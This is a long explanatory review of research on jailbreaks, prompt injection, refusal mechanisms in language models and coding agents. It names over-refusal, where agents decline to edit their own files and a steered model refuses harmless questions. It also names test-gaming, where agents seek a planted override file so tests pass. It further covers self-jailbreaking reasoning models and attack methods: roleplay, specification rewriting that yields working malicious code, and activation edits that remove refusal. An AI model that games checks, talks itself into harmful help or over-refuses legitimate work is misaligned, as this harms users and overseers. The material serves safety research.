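# How framing and task structure lead language models into harmful behaviour, and how ordinary developer requests differ from malicious use

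## Requests, refusals and the user's purpose

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models to follow instructions, but also to refuse requests they are taught to treat as harmful. A model may refuse a request in one form but do the same thing when the request is worded differently, gives a different purpose or is presented as a different kind of work. People who want help with something harmful exploit this. Software developers routinely send requests in the same forms with no such aim, because their job is to fix, complete and test code.

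### Where refusals come from

A model first learns from a very large body of text, so it can write about dangerous subjects as well as harmless ones. In the safety training that follows, developers show the model requests paired with the answers they want, then let it produce its own answers and reward the better ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's older approach, which treated every request as either safe or unsafe and trained the model to comply fully or refuse outright.

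Refusal training works on openly malicious requests, but it is brittle when the wording hides the user's purpose, because the model has learned to judge requests by their apparent intent. The OpenAI team asked o3, a model trained this way, one technical question about pyrotechnics in two wordings that requested the same figures. The model gave the figures when the wording was drier and refused the other version.

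Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer rather than the request. A grader gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is the product *h* × *s*. A clearly dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is safe but unhelpful. General guidance that leaves out the operational detail can receive a substantial reward, as can a refusal that suggests a safe alternative. The method is meant for *dual-use requests*, which serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose depending on who makes them and why. OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one with each method, and tested them on prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model did better on dual-use requests and about as well on malicious ones. A model trained this way can also answer part of a question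 instead of having to answer or refuse the whole.

Some apparent refusals come from safety classifiers rather than from the model itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that run beside the main model and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made the cybersecurity margin much wider for Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic acknowledges that biologists' legitimate questions were also diverted, in their case to a less capable model.

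How much this burdens honest users depends on the subject. The early system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 0.38% to the refusal rate on 5,000 sampled conversations and 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the refusal rate on live traffic to 0.05%. Their classifiers check each answer together with the request that produced it, which helps to expose answers written in substitute words. A classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. But these systems guard mainly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about. The figures are a poor guide to programming, where honest work looks much more like the misuse a classifier has to catch.

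### From chatbot to coding agent

A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. A *coding agent* is a language model that reads files, runs programs and revises its work over many steps. To do this it needs a harness, which Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes as the software scaffold that helps a model write and edit code. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, works in a loop that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the task is complete.

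According to the programmer Simon Willison, most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful ones run code. A session usually opens with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see and that is sometimes hundreds of lines long. File contents, error messages and test reports come after it. In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, the harness adds a line to the model's context reporting that two tests failed and fourteen passed.

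Much of the text that shapes an agent's next step comes from sources other than the user. The harmful part of a task may be in a file that the user mentions only in passing. The agent may refuse at the first step or at the fortieth, after it has done most of the work. A mistake can also take effect before anyone reviews it, because the agent may have already run the command.

### Framing and task structure

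*Framing* is the role, purpose, permission or setting stated with a request. *Task structure* is the form of the work requested. To see the difference in a harmless case, suppose someone asks at what temperature water boils at 3,000 metres, which is about 90 °C.

A user who wants to know the boiling point of water at a certain altitude can ask the model directly. They can also add context, such as that they teach cookery in a mountain town, that the figure is for a character in a novel, or that the head of the school has approved the lesson. These additions change the framing, but the model is still answering a question. Alternatively, the user can set a task that the model needs the same number to finish, without asking a question. They might send a table of altitudes and boiling points with one cell empty, a short program that returns the wrong temperature along with a test that fails until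 the program is fixed, or a piece of work in which a *validator* (a program that checks whether work meets stated conditions) reports a missing field.

Framing and task structure can vary independently. For example, the cookery teacher might also send the failing test. Real attacks often change both, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one mattered. Theories differ on why either would make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

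### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A *jailbreak* is an input or setup designed to get a model to do what it would refuse if asked directly. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in the attack technique catalogue of the American research organisation MITRE, lists the common strategies. Several use framing, such as assigned roles and fictional settings, while others use task structure, such as strict output formats. The entry also covers altering the model itself, which anyone can do if its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public.

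Jailbreaks differ greatly in what they get a model to do. Anthropic calls one minor if it reaches only the safety margin or ambiguous territory, narrow if it unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them.

In a *prompt injection* attack, a third party plants the instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the target is the limits set by the model's developer. David C argues that injection may never have a complete fix, because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data and only predicts the next piece of text. Coding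 agents are exposed to injection because they process files, web pages and error messages that other people wrote.

Willison (2024) complained that people keep saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Willison's definition requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text in one prompt, so the attacker can be a user of that application. When someone other than the user writes the untrusted text, David C calls it *indirect* prompt injection.

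### Four cases

Putting the user's purpose beside the wording and the result gives four cases:

- **The open attacker** wants something harmful and asks for it plainly. Safety training was built for this person.
- **The disguised attacker** wants the same thing but writes like a developer, with a bug to fix, a test to pass or a specification to fill in.
- **The ordinary session** is a developer asking for legitimate work and getting it.
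- **The accident** is a developer asking for legitimate work while the agent causes harm that nobody intended. Willison quotes Anthropic's own documentation as warning that letting Claude run arbitrary commands can end in data loss or system corruption.

Prompt injection falls outside the four, since the user is honest and the attacker is somebody else.

The disguised attacker and the ordinary developer may send exactly the same words, and an episode in June 2026 shows the difficulty this creates. Researchers at Amazon tried Fable 5 on code containing known or planted flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read their report, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that tested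 the patches. The US government responded with export controls on the model. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials to regard the technique as a jailbreak.

Moussouris denied that it was a bypass at all, since finding, fixing and testing are everyday work for defenders. Anthropic later called it a "minor" jailbreak, while noting that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Weaker models could produce the same demonstration, which supports Moussouris on how much harm was at stake but doesn't settle what to call the request. The senders were testing safeguards, but a plain request to fix code would not have revealed whether they were testers, attackers or developers with a bug. Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but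 also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

### What the percentages count

A *refusal rate* is the share of requests that a model refuses, so it depends on what counts as a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of safety-training data, counts any response that does not provide the requested information. That definition is too broad for agents, which often fail for technical reasons. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026), which evaluates cybersecurity agents, therefore does not count failed commands, missing files, connection errors or early finishes as refusals.

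Methods for detecting refusals are also rough. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts an agent's turn as a refusal if it contains text, calls no tool and matches a list of apology or policy phrases, or if the provider's content filter is triggered. On one of the study's two benchmarks, a run could contain a refusal and still score points because a later attempt answered correctly. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) counts the model's own refusals and the provider's blocks separately, out of the same total, before adding them, so readers can at least see whether the model or the provider refused.

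*Over-refusal* is the refusal of a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. It happens in quite innocent work. During the trials for *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, some agents declined to edit the files they had been given, on the ground that the code might be malicious. The researchers added a note stating that the files were the agents' own, and one model still refused in one run. (The note was itself a piece of framing, for an honest purpose.)

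An average refusal rate can hide frequent refusals by a single model. *SkillShield* (2026) tested written security rules for coding agents on 731 ordinary software tasks. Rules that named dangerous command patterns in advance led agents to refuse 0.11 to 0.14% of tasks on average. Rules distilled from earlier failures had less predictable effects, and one set raised a single model's refusal rate to 16.3%. The experiment counted only refusals, so it doesn't show whether the agents could finish the tasks they accepted.

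*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful attempts that a study counts as successful, by a criterion that differs between studies. An "attempt" here is usually a goal, such as one harmful request, which may get many tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how much the number of tries matters. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one try and 98% with 392. They took 392 from a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, and the other scored 31% with one response per request.

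Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides which attempts succeeded, also distort the rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models are equally vulnerable, with a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes for one model and undercounts them for the other.

A successful attack can mean that the model did not refuse, that it produced harmful text, or that it produced something that works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the gap between the first two. They translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data and sent them to three small open models. A keyword check, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that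 graded the answers for specificity and convincingness gave 2.7%. The researchers also read one model's replies by hand and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. The keyword check counts such a reply as a successful attack, while the definition in *Refuse without Refusal* would make it a refusal. Nobody had independently validated the grader in this setting, so 2.7% cannot be taken as the true rate either, but the hand inspection leaves little doubt that 96.0% is further off.

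Even strict grading of the text does not measure the third outcome, because specific and convincing instructions can be wrong. Bypassing the safeguards may itself make the instructions less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered a set of difficult science questions with 74.2% accuracy. Under two jailbreaks that scattered the request and disguised the answer, accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. The loss varies with the technique, so a low score under one jailbreak does not guarantee a low score under another.

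When the output is code, a study can test the third outcome directly by running it. CyberGym, a benchmark used in *Abliterated, but Better?*, gives an agent a description of a flaw and the codebase from before it was fixed, and the agent has to reproduce the flaw. A coding agent is better placed than a chatbot to do this because it can run its code, read the error message and try again.

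## Why framing works: theory and measurements inside models

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early attempt to explain jailbreaks in general, proposes two ways in which safety training fails. *Competing objectives* arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set those aims against one another. *Mismatched generalisation* arises because a model learns from much more, and more varied, text than its safety training covers, so it can carry out kinds of request it never learned to refuse.

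*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) places stated purposes such as teaching or research under the first explanation. A stated purpose strengthens the model's pull towards being helpful without changing the request. Wei and colleagues place unusual output formats under the second explanation, because models learn many formats that safety training doesn't cover.

They used both ideas to build new attacks and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, among the strongest models of the time. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests. Wording mattered a good deal. One attack ruled out the usual phrases of a refusal, and it stopped working entirely when the researchers reversed its instructions. (They counted any on-topic answer as a success, accurate or not.)

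This was good evidence that the two ideas help people find attacks, but weaker evidence about why the attacks work. The experiments looked only at inputs and outputs, and one can classify almost any successful jailbreak under one idea or the other afterwards. Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not fix the problem by itself, because competing objectives come from what developers train for, whatever the model's size, and a more capable model may gain abilities faster than safety training extends to them.

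Later researchers looked for these competing objectives inside models. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) linked them to particular attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, in one small open model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Disabling some heads made attacks succeed more often, and the paper interprets these heads as part of the model's defence against harmful instructions. Disabling others made attacks succeed less often, and the paper interprets these as helping the model continue a text already begun.

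### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises the list at each layer. One can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the average point for harmful requests differs from the average point for harmless ones, the line from one average to the other is a *direction*.

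Researchers can measure how far a new request lies along a direction, often with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations, but this shows only a correlation. To test for a cause, they can change the activation along that direction and see whether the answer changes.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested the effects of removing and adding a direction in the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (weights). To find the direction, they subtracted the average activation for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is **r**. Removing it from an activation **x** gives **x** − (**r**·**x**)**r**, which has no component along **r**. After this edit, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests largely stopped refusing.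 Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

Surrounding text could still affect the outcome after this edit. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, a permanent version of the edit succeeded against Llama 2 7B 79.9% of the time without a system prompt and 22.6% of the time with the default one. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

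More recent work complicates the single-direction account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although they shared a component whose removal suppressed every kind. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction that removed refusal from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi tried the edit on four open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It worked less reliably than on chat models and damaged the models' general abilities. A single direction therefore describes refusal well in the chat models of 2023 and 2024, but less well in at least some later models.

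### Registering harm without refusing

A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests could represent either the harm or the refusal that normally follows it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished the two by examining harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. They took activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn.

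At the end of the instruction, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it went on to accept were close to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were close to those of harmless requests it accepted. The first position seems to carry information about harm and the second about the coming response. Zhao and colleagues also report that the directions representing these two kinds of information are nearly unrelated in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

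To test causation, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the model's internal representation of a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting it along the refusal direction generally didn't change the answer, which they took to mean that the model's judgement of harm had not changed.

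The second half of that inference is weakly supported. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that "No" answers the question and so is hardly a refusal. One of the researchers conceded that the refusal direction may be shallow and only make words associated with refusing more likely. In that case it would favour "No" however the model judged the request. The test still shows that the two directions do different things, and the evidence that the harmfulness direction concerns harm is fairly strong.

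The separation could explain why framing works, because a frame could suppress refusal while the harm signal stays high. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in only some jailbreaks. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) had found that successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the harm signal in most of the models it tested. But the techniques that lowered it most were not the most successful, so a weaker harm signal cannot fully explain why jailbreaks work either.

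Much of the disagreement may come from lumping different attacks together. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three kinds on Llama 3.1 8B:

- Assigning the model a persona lowered the refusal signal and left the harm signal high.
- Rewording the request lowered the harm signal, while the refusal signal stayed active.
- Hiding the request in code lowered both, so that it looked much like a harmless request.

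The reworded requests are hard to explain simply, because the model answered them even though the refusal signal was active. Chua and colleagues also took measurements over the first 32 tokens of the answer and found that the harm signal had returned, strongly for the persona and the rewording and moderately for the code. They conclude that it returns too late to change an answer the model has already started.

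Training a model so that the two signals rise together cut the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of its original level in each of two models. This is consistent with the proposed explanation, but the training also included examples of refusing harmful requests, which could account for part of the reduction.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader reason to doubt that all jailbreaks work through a single mechanism. The researchers collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods and trained probes to predict success using only the model's activations on the prompt. On methods included in training, the probes were at least 70% accurate in all five models and above 80% in three. When a method was held out of training, mean accuracy on it was typically below 70% and many probes did worse than guessing, apparently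 because the activation patterns that predict success differ between methods.

Probes can also mislead researchers about what they detect. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests relied heavily on sentence patterns and trigger words. With one set of harmless text for comparison, the probes scored 99 to 100% on four collections of malicious requests, but 18 to 37% on versions that controlled for those cues. A high reading on a "harm" probe may therefore mean only that a request is phrased like the harmful examples. In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by having a language model rewrite harmful requests in the style of harmless ones, and harmless requests in the style of harmful ones. In three open models of up to 27 billion parameters, their probes could still predict refusal before the model produced any output.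 They note that this does not establish that the models use the information the probes detect.

### What roleplay changes

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, combined matched requests with interventions. For each harmful request, they wrote a harmless one with the same topic and form, then placed both in the same four professional scenarios, such as historical case analysis. Without roleplay, four open models refused between 41.0 and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection of requests. With roleplay, the average refusal rate was between 0 and 10.4%.

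They measured the gap between the average activations of the harmful requests and their twins, both without roleplay (**r**) and with it (**d**). The ratio (**d**·**r**)/(**r**·**r**) gives the share of the original gap that remains along its original direction. It is near 1 if the gap in that direction is about as large as before, and near 0 if it has almost disappeared.

In the later layers of three models, when roleplay had overturned a refusal, the ratio was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the answer. When the model still refused under roleplay, the ratio at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Most of the harm signal remains at the request, but little of it reaches the start of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call this loss *safety-relay attenuation*.

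One flaw is that most of the roleplay prompts also lacked a short system message that the plain prompts had. However, Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition.

The interventions strengthen the case. With the prompt unchanged, restoring the lost difference at the start of the answer brought refusal back to 100% in the best settings. Removing the corresponding signal from plain requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. These first results are exploratory because Chowdhury and colleagues found and tested the directions on the same requests. They then ran further experiments on held-out requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the output of three attention heads with their output from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points. Doing the same with random groups of heads did not have this effect. The reverse swap raised harmful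 compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads are part of the cause but probably not all of it.

The parts of a roleplay prompt also depended on each other. Adding a scenario to instructions about the task and its output raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points on average, and adding those instructions to a scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding a persona to the combination raised it by another 12.4. The instructions are closer to task structure than to framing, so the task may account for much of the effect of what people call a roleplay attack.

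Strengthening the harm signal to restore refusal also makes models refuse more harmless requests. Reversing the effect of the scenario raised refusal of the harmless twins by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a similar contrast between detecting harm and restoring refusal in a very small model under a different attack. Reading the harm signal identified every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms, but the best attempts to restore refusal by strengthening the signal also made the model refuse 40 to 50% of harmless requests.

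### Engineering specifications and task modes

In *SpecCloak*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a kind of framing that is closer to ordinary software work than roleplay is. They wrote 104 malicious programming tasks from a benchmark both as plain requests and as engineering specifications, each with and without explicit risk words, such as the name of a type of malware. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of five open models refused.

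| Model | Plain, risk words | Plain, no risk words | Specification, risk words | Specification, no risk words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100.0 | 66.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.0 | 41.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 54.8 | 8.7 | 6.7 |

Removing risk words from plain requests prevented a large share of the refusals. But risk words cannot explain the main result, because models refused specifications that contained them far less often than plain requests that did not.

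The comparison cannot show which feature of the specifications was responsible, because they differed from the plain requests in length, stated role, technical detail and output instructions. Framing and task structure therefore changed together. Low refusal also did not always mean usable code. Of Mistral's 104 responses to specifications without risk words, 53 were garbled.

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in refusals to a *task mode*, a learned way of working triggered by a familiar kind of input. In training text, specifications often appear alongside code that implements them, so a specification may lead a model to start implementing, much as an error report leads it to start debugging. This idea combines the two explanations from 2023, since the habit of implementing competes with refusal, and safety training may have contained few harmful requests written as specifications.

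To look for such a mode, they built a direction from harmless programming tasks only. They asked each model to implement, copy, explain or review the same functions, then took the difference between instructions that call for code (implementing and copying) and those that call for commentary (explaining and reviewing). Harmful specifications scored higher along this direction than the matching plain requests in all five models, with and without risk words. A second direction, which separated implementing from copying, gave mixed results. The models were evidently set to output code, but it is less clear whether they were set to implement something.

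In a further control on 16 harmless tasks, asking for code without an explanation raised the score by 0.169 to 0.491, while changing the layout from prose to separate fields moved it by no more than 0.025 either way. The direction therefore responds to the kind of output requested and hardly at all to whether the request looks like a technical document.

The measurements also suggest that a specification does not work by making a request look harmless. Removing risk words from a plain request moved its activations closer to those of harmless requests. Rewriting the request as a specification without risk words moved its activations further from those of harmless requests than the plain version's were, but refusal still fell.

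Chen and colleagues then computed the average difference in activations between specifications without risk words and plain requests that contained them. They added this difference to the activations of plain requests that the models had refused. At the chosen strengths, this ended every refusal in all five models, and between 70.7% and 100% of the new responses contained code.

The random controls make this result less impressive. In Qwen3 8B, a random change of the same size ended 42 of 63 refusals, often because the model produced garbled text. In Llama 3 8B, eight random changes each ended between 0 and 53 of 58 refusals. Llama 2 7B kept refusing under its random control, so the effect in that model looks specific to the direction.

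The direction they added also differed from the one they had used to measure code output. The analysis therefore calls it "unestablished" whether the shift towards code output causes the fall in refusal. The paper's conclusion describes a validated mechanism in which the task mode overrides the risk signal, but the more cautious statement in the analysis fits the data. A direct test would be to give a model a specification, remove only the shift towards code output, and check whether refusal returns.

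The practical effect was smaller than the refusal rates suggest. Chen and colleagues automated the rewriting and tested the attack on eight models, including commercial ones. They ran the code in an isolated environment and counted a success only when it finished and showed the expected malicious behaviour. The models refused only 10.31% of the 1,280 cases, but the attack succeeded in just 370 (28.91%). Each model had a single attempt and could not run its code and correct it, as a coding agent would. The specification form accounted for part of the success. When they tested the automated rewriting without it on four models, successes fell by roughly a quarter to two fifths.

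### Models that supply their own excuse

In all these experiments someone else wrote the frame, but Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning models sometimes invent their own. Given a plainly harmful request with no stated purpose, a model might assume in its chain of thought that the user was a security professional testing defences, or that the question was hypothetical, and then help.

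The models had become more compliant after further training on harmless mathematics, science or programming problems. When asked directly, they complied with fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests before this training and with 60 to 95% after it. An answer counted as compliance if it reached at least the second level of a five-level harm scale. Self-jailbreaking appeared in 20 to 60% of the compliant answers, so other causes must account for the rest. The affected models came from several families and had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. One had trained on only 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the typical phrases of self-jailbreaking in them.

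These models could still identify harm. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, they classified 95 to 99% of them as unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the models wrote in their chain of thought that the request was harmful or illegal before finding a reason to comply.

Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses themselves had an effect, using 102 examples from one model. Whenever the model wrote a self-jailbreaking sentence, they regenerated that sentence until it contained no excuse, keeping everything before it the same. The original sentences raised the model's score along a compliance direction by 3.1 on average and lowered its score along a perceived-harm direction by 2.9. The replacements barely changed either score. Increasing the perceived-harm score after an excuse restored refusals, and larger increases restored more of them. This differs from the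 roleplay result, where the harm signal at the request mostly survived. A model may classify a request as harmful when asked and still give that fact less and less weight as its reasoning continues.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that a refusal signal dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer in reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, while models that did well showed little or no drop. Chowdhury and colleagues saw the harm signal fade at a similar position. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the reasoning itself also affects the outcome, since holding a particular chain of thought fixed made the final decision much more predictable.

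Yong and Bach retrained one 7-billion-parameter model to prevent self-jailbreaking by mixing in just 50 examples of reasoning about safety. The retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe responses still contained traces of self-jailbreaking, but the model mostly stopped acting on its excuses, apparently because the added examples had made it less compliant overall.

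### From small open models to deployed systems

Nearly all the interventions described so far used open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, because outside researchers need the weights to edit activations. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the results from GPT-OSS-20B show that their finding need not hold for a newer model, even a fairly small one.

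There is good evidence that probes can read information about harm from the activations of commercial models. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe was nearly as robust as separate classifier models. Google uses probes in deployed Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The evidence for hacking is newer, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves open whether its probes would work in other deployed systems.

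These probes were built to detect misuse. They do not show that a frame works by preventing the harm signal from triggering refusal, as it seems to in the small models.

At Anthropic, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced internal mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread examined one refusal in which the model had to assemble the name of a weapon from its letters. The name activated features (internal patterns that stand for a concept) related to weapons, then features for harmful requests and refusals. The researchers found no feature for the specific thing the user had asked for, so the refusal seems to have depended on a dangerous word. This evidence comes from a single prompt, but it fits the effect of risk words in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

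The change in behaviour carries over to commercial models, whether or not the same changes happen inside them. When Chen and colleagues tried their optimised attack on GPT-5.6-terra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, it refused one of 160 malicious tasks and produced working malicious code for 27. Results varied widely between systems. Kimi2.7-Code refused 74 of the same tasks and produced working malicious code for 17.

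## Experiments that change only the framing

When Chen and colleagues rewrote malicious requests as specifications, they changed both the framing and the task structure. Other researchers have kept the task the same and changed only the words around it, so they can attribute any difference in behaviour to those words.

In *Mapping the Exploitation Surface*, Mouzouni (2026) changed only the system prompts of coding agents. The agents had an ordinary programming exercise with a hidden way to cheat, and nobody asked them for anything harmful. Mouzouni tested which of 36 sentences in the system prompt made them look for the cheat.

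### One sentence in the system prompt

Each trial ran in its own container, an isolated computing environment without network access. The agent had to write a short function, such as one that sorts a list, then run a test program, get five passes out of five and submit the score.

Mouzouni planted a flaw in the test program. Before testing anything, the program checked for a hidden override file and, if the file existed, reported five passes. An agent could discover this by reading the program's code. The function and the file's name and location varied, so no two trials were identical.

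The system prompt consisted of a role, one sentence that varied, and an instruction to respect all rules and access policies. That sentence had 36 versions in 12 groups, each based on a guess about what leads agents to cheat. Some promised a bonus, threatened dismissal or set a deadline. Others praised the agent's ability, pointed out that nothing in the container would last, or claimed that finding weaknesses improves security. Most combinations of sentence and model had 50 trials.

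A keyword detector determined the outcome of each trial, flagging it if any of the agent's tool calls contained one of 11 terms, such as "override" or "bypass", in the command, file path or content.

The detector flagged none of Claude Sonnet 4's 150 trials at baseline. It flagged 59 of 150 (39%) when the sentence described the work as a puzzle that might involve hidden clues, and 51 of 150 (34%) when the sentence described a capture-the-flag contest, a security game in which players hunt for a hidden token. The table gives the percentage of flagged trials for all seven models. The first two figures for Claude Sonnet 4 come from Mouzouni's November 2026 revision. The other percentages come from the original April version, with a range where Mouzouni repeated a condition.

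| Model | Released | Puzzle | Capture the flag | Told to check for hidden files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 20 | 8–10 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0 | 14 | 4–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 39 | 34 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 8–10 | 10–14 | 6–12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | March 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

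With this many comparisons, several of the smaller figures could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 had no flagged trials in 2,250. Mouzouni suggested in April that the model stays within the task's own directory whatever the framing, but could not distinguish this from the effects of safety training. The two models from March 2026 also had near-zero rates of flagged trials, although the smaller one may be too weak to find the flaw.

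The sentences with large effects all suggested that there was something to find. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 22% when told it was a software engineer working on a project that might contain "easter eggs" (hidden extras). A sentence about competing in a coding challenge produced only 4%, so a playful or competitive tone doesn't explain the result. But the puzzle and capture-the-flag sentences replaced the software engineer role, which may explain part of their larger effect.

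Rewards, threats, deadlines, claims of authority and assurances that nothing would be permanent had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4. The roles closest to a claim of authority, penetration tester and red-team member (people who attack a system to test it), produced results of 8% and 10%, below what the experiment could reliably detect.

That limit was about 15%. Suppose the detector flags none of 50 baseline trials. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, another condition then needs at least 6 flagged trials out of 50 to differ significantly. A sentence with a true flag rate of 15% would reach that threshold about 78% of the time, but one with a true rate of 5% would reach it only about 4% of the time. So if the promise of a bonus led one agent in twenty to look for a backdoor, these results would probably not reveal it.

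### From "exploitation" to "backdoor-seeking"

In April, Mouzouni called every flagged trial an exploitation and argued that the agents had reinterpreted the task to include using the flaw. Mouzouni then checked each claim against the code and result files. The corrected version, retitled *Invitations to Search*, claims only that some sentences lead agents to look for a backdoor.

The harness could not show that an agent had used the override file, because the file was in place from the start and the test program would report five passes whether or not the agent had found it. The detector could not show this either, because it flagged any trial in which a command merely opened the file.

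Three published traces of flagged trials show how broadly the label "exploitation" was applied. In each one, the agent read the test program, went to the file that the program named and disclosed the file in its final report. Two of the agents, one given the capture-the-flag sentence and the other the easter-egg sentence, also wrote correct solutions and reported the file as a finding or a defect, roughly as a good tester would. The third agent had a permissive prompt with no instruction to respect rules, and it tried the shortcut before writing its solution. These traces come from a separate small run because the main experiment saved none, so it is unknown how many of the 59 puzzle trials were equally innocent.

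The detector could also miss an agent that saw the file by listing the contents of a hidden folder without typing any of the keywords, and it could wrongly flag an agent that happened to use a keyword in its own code.

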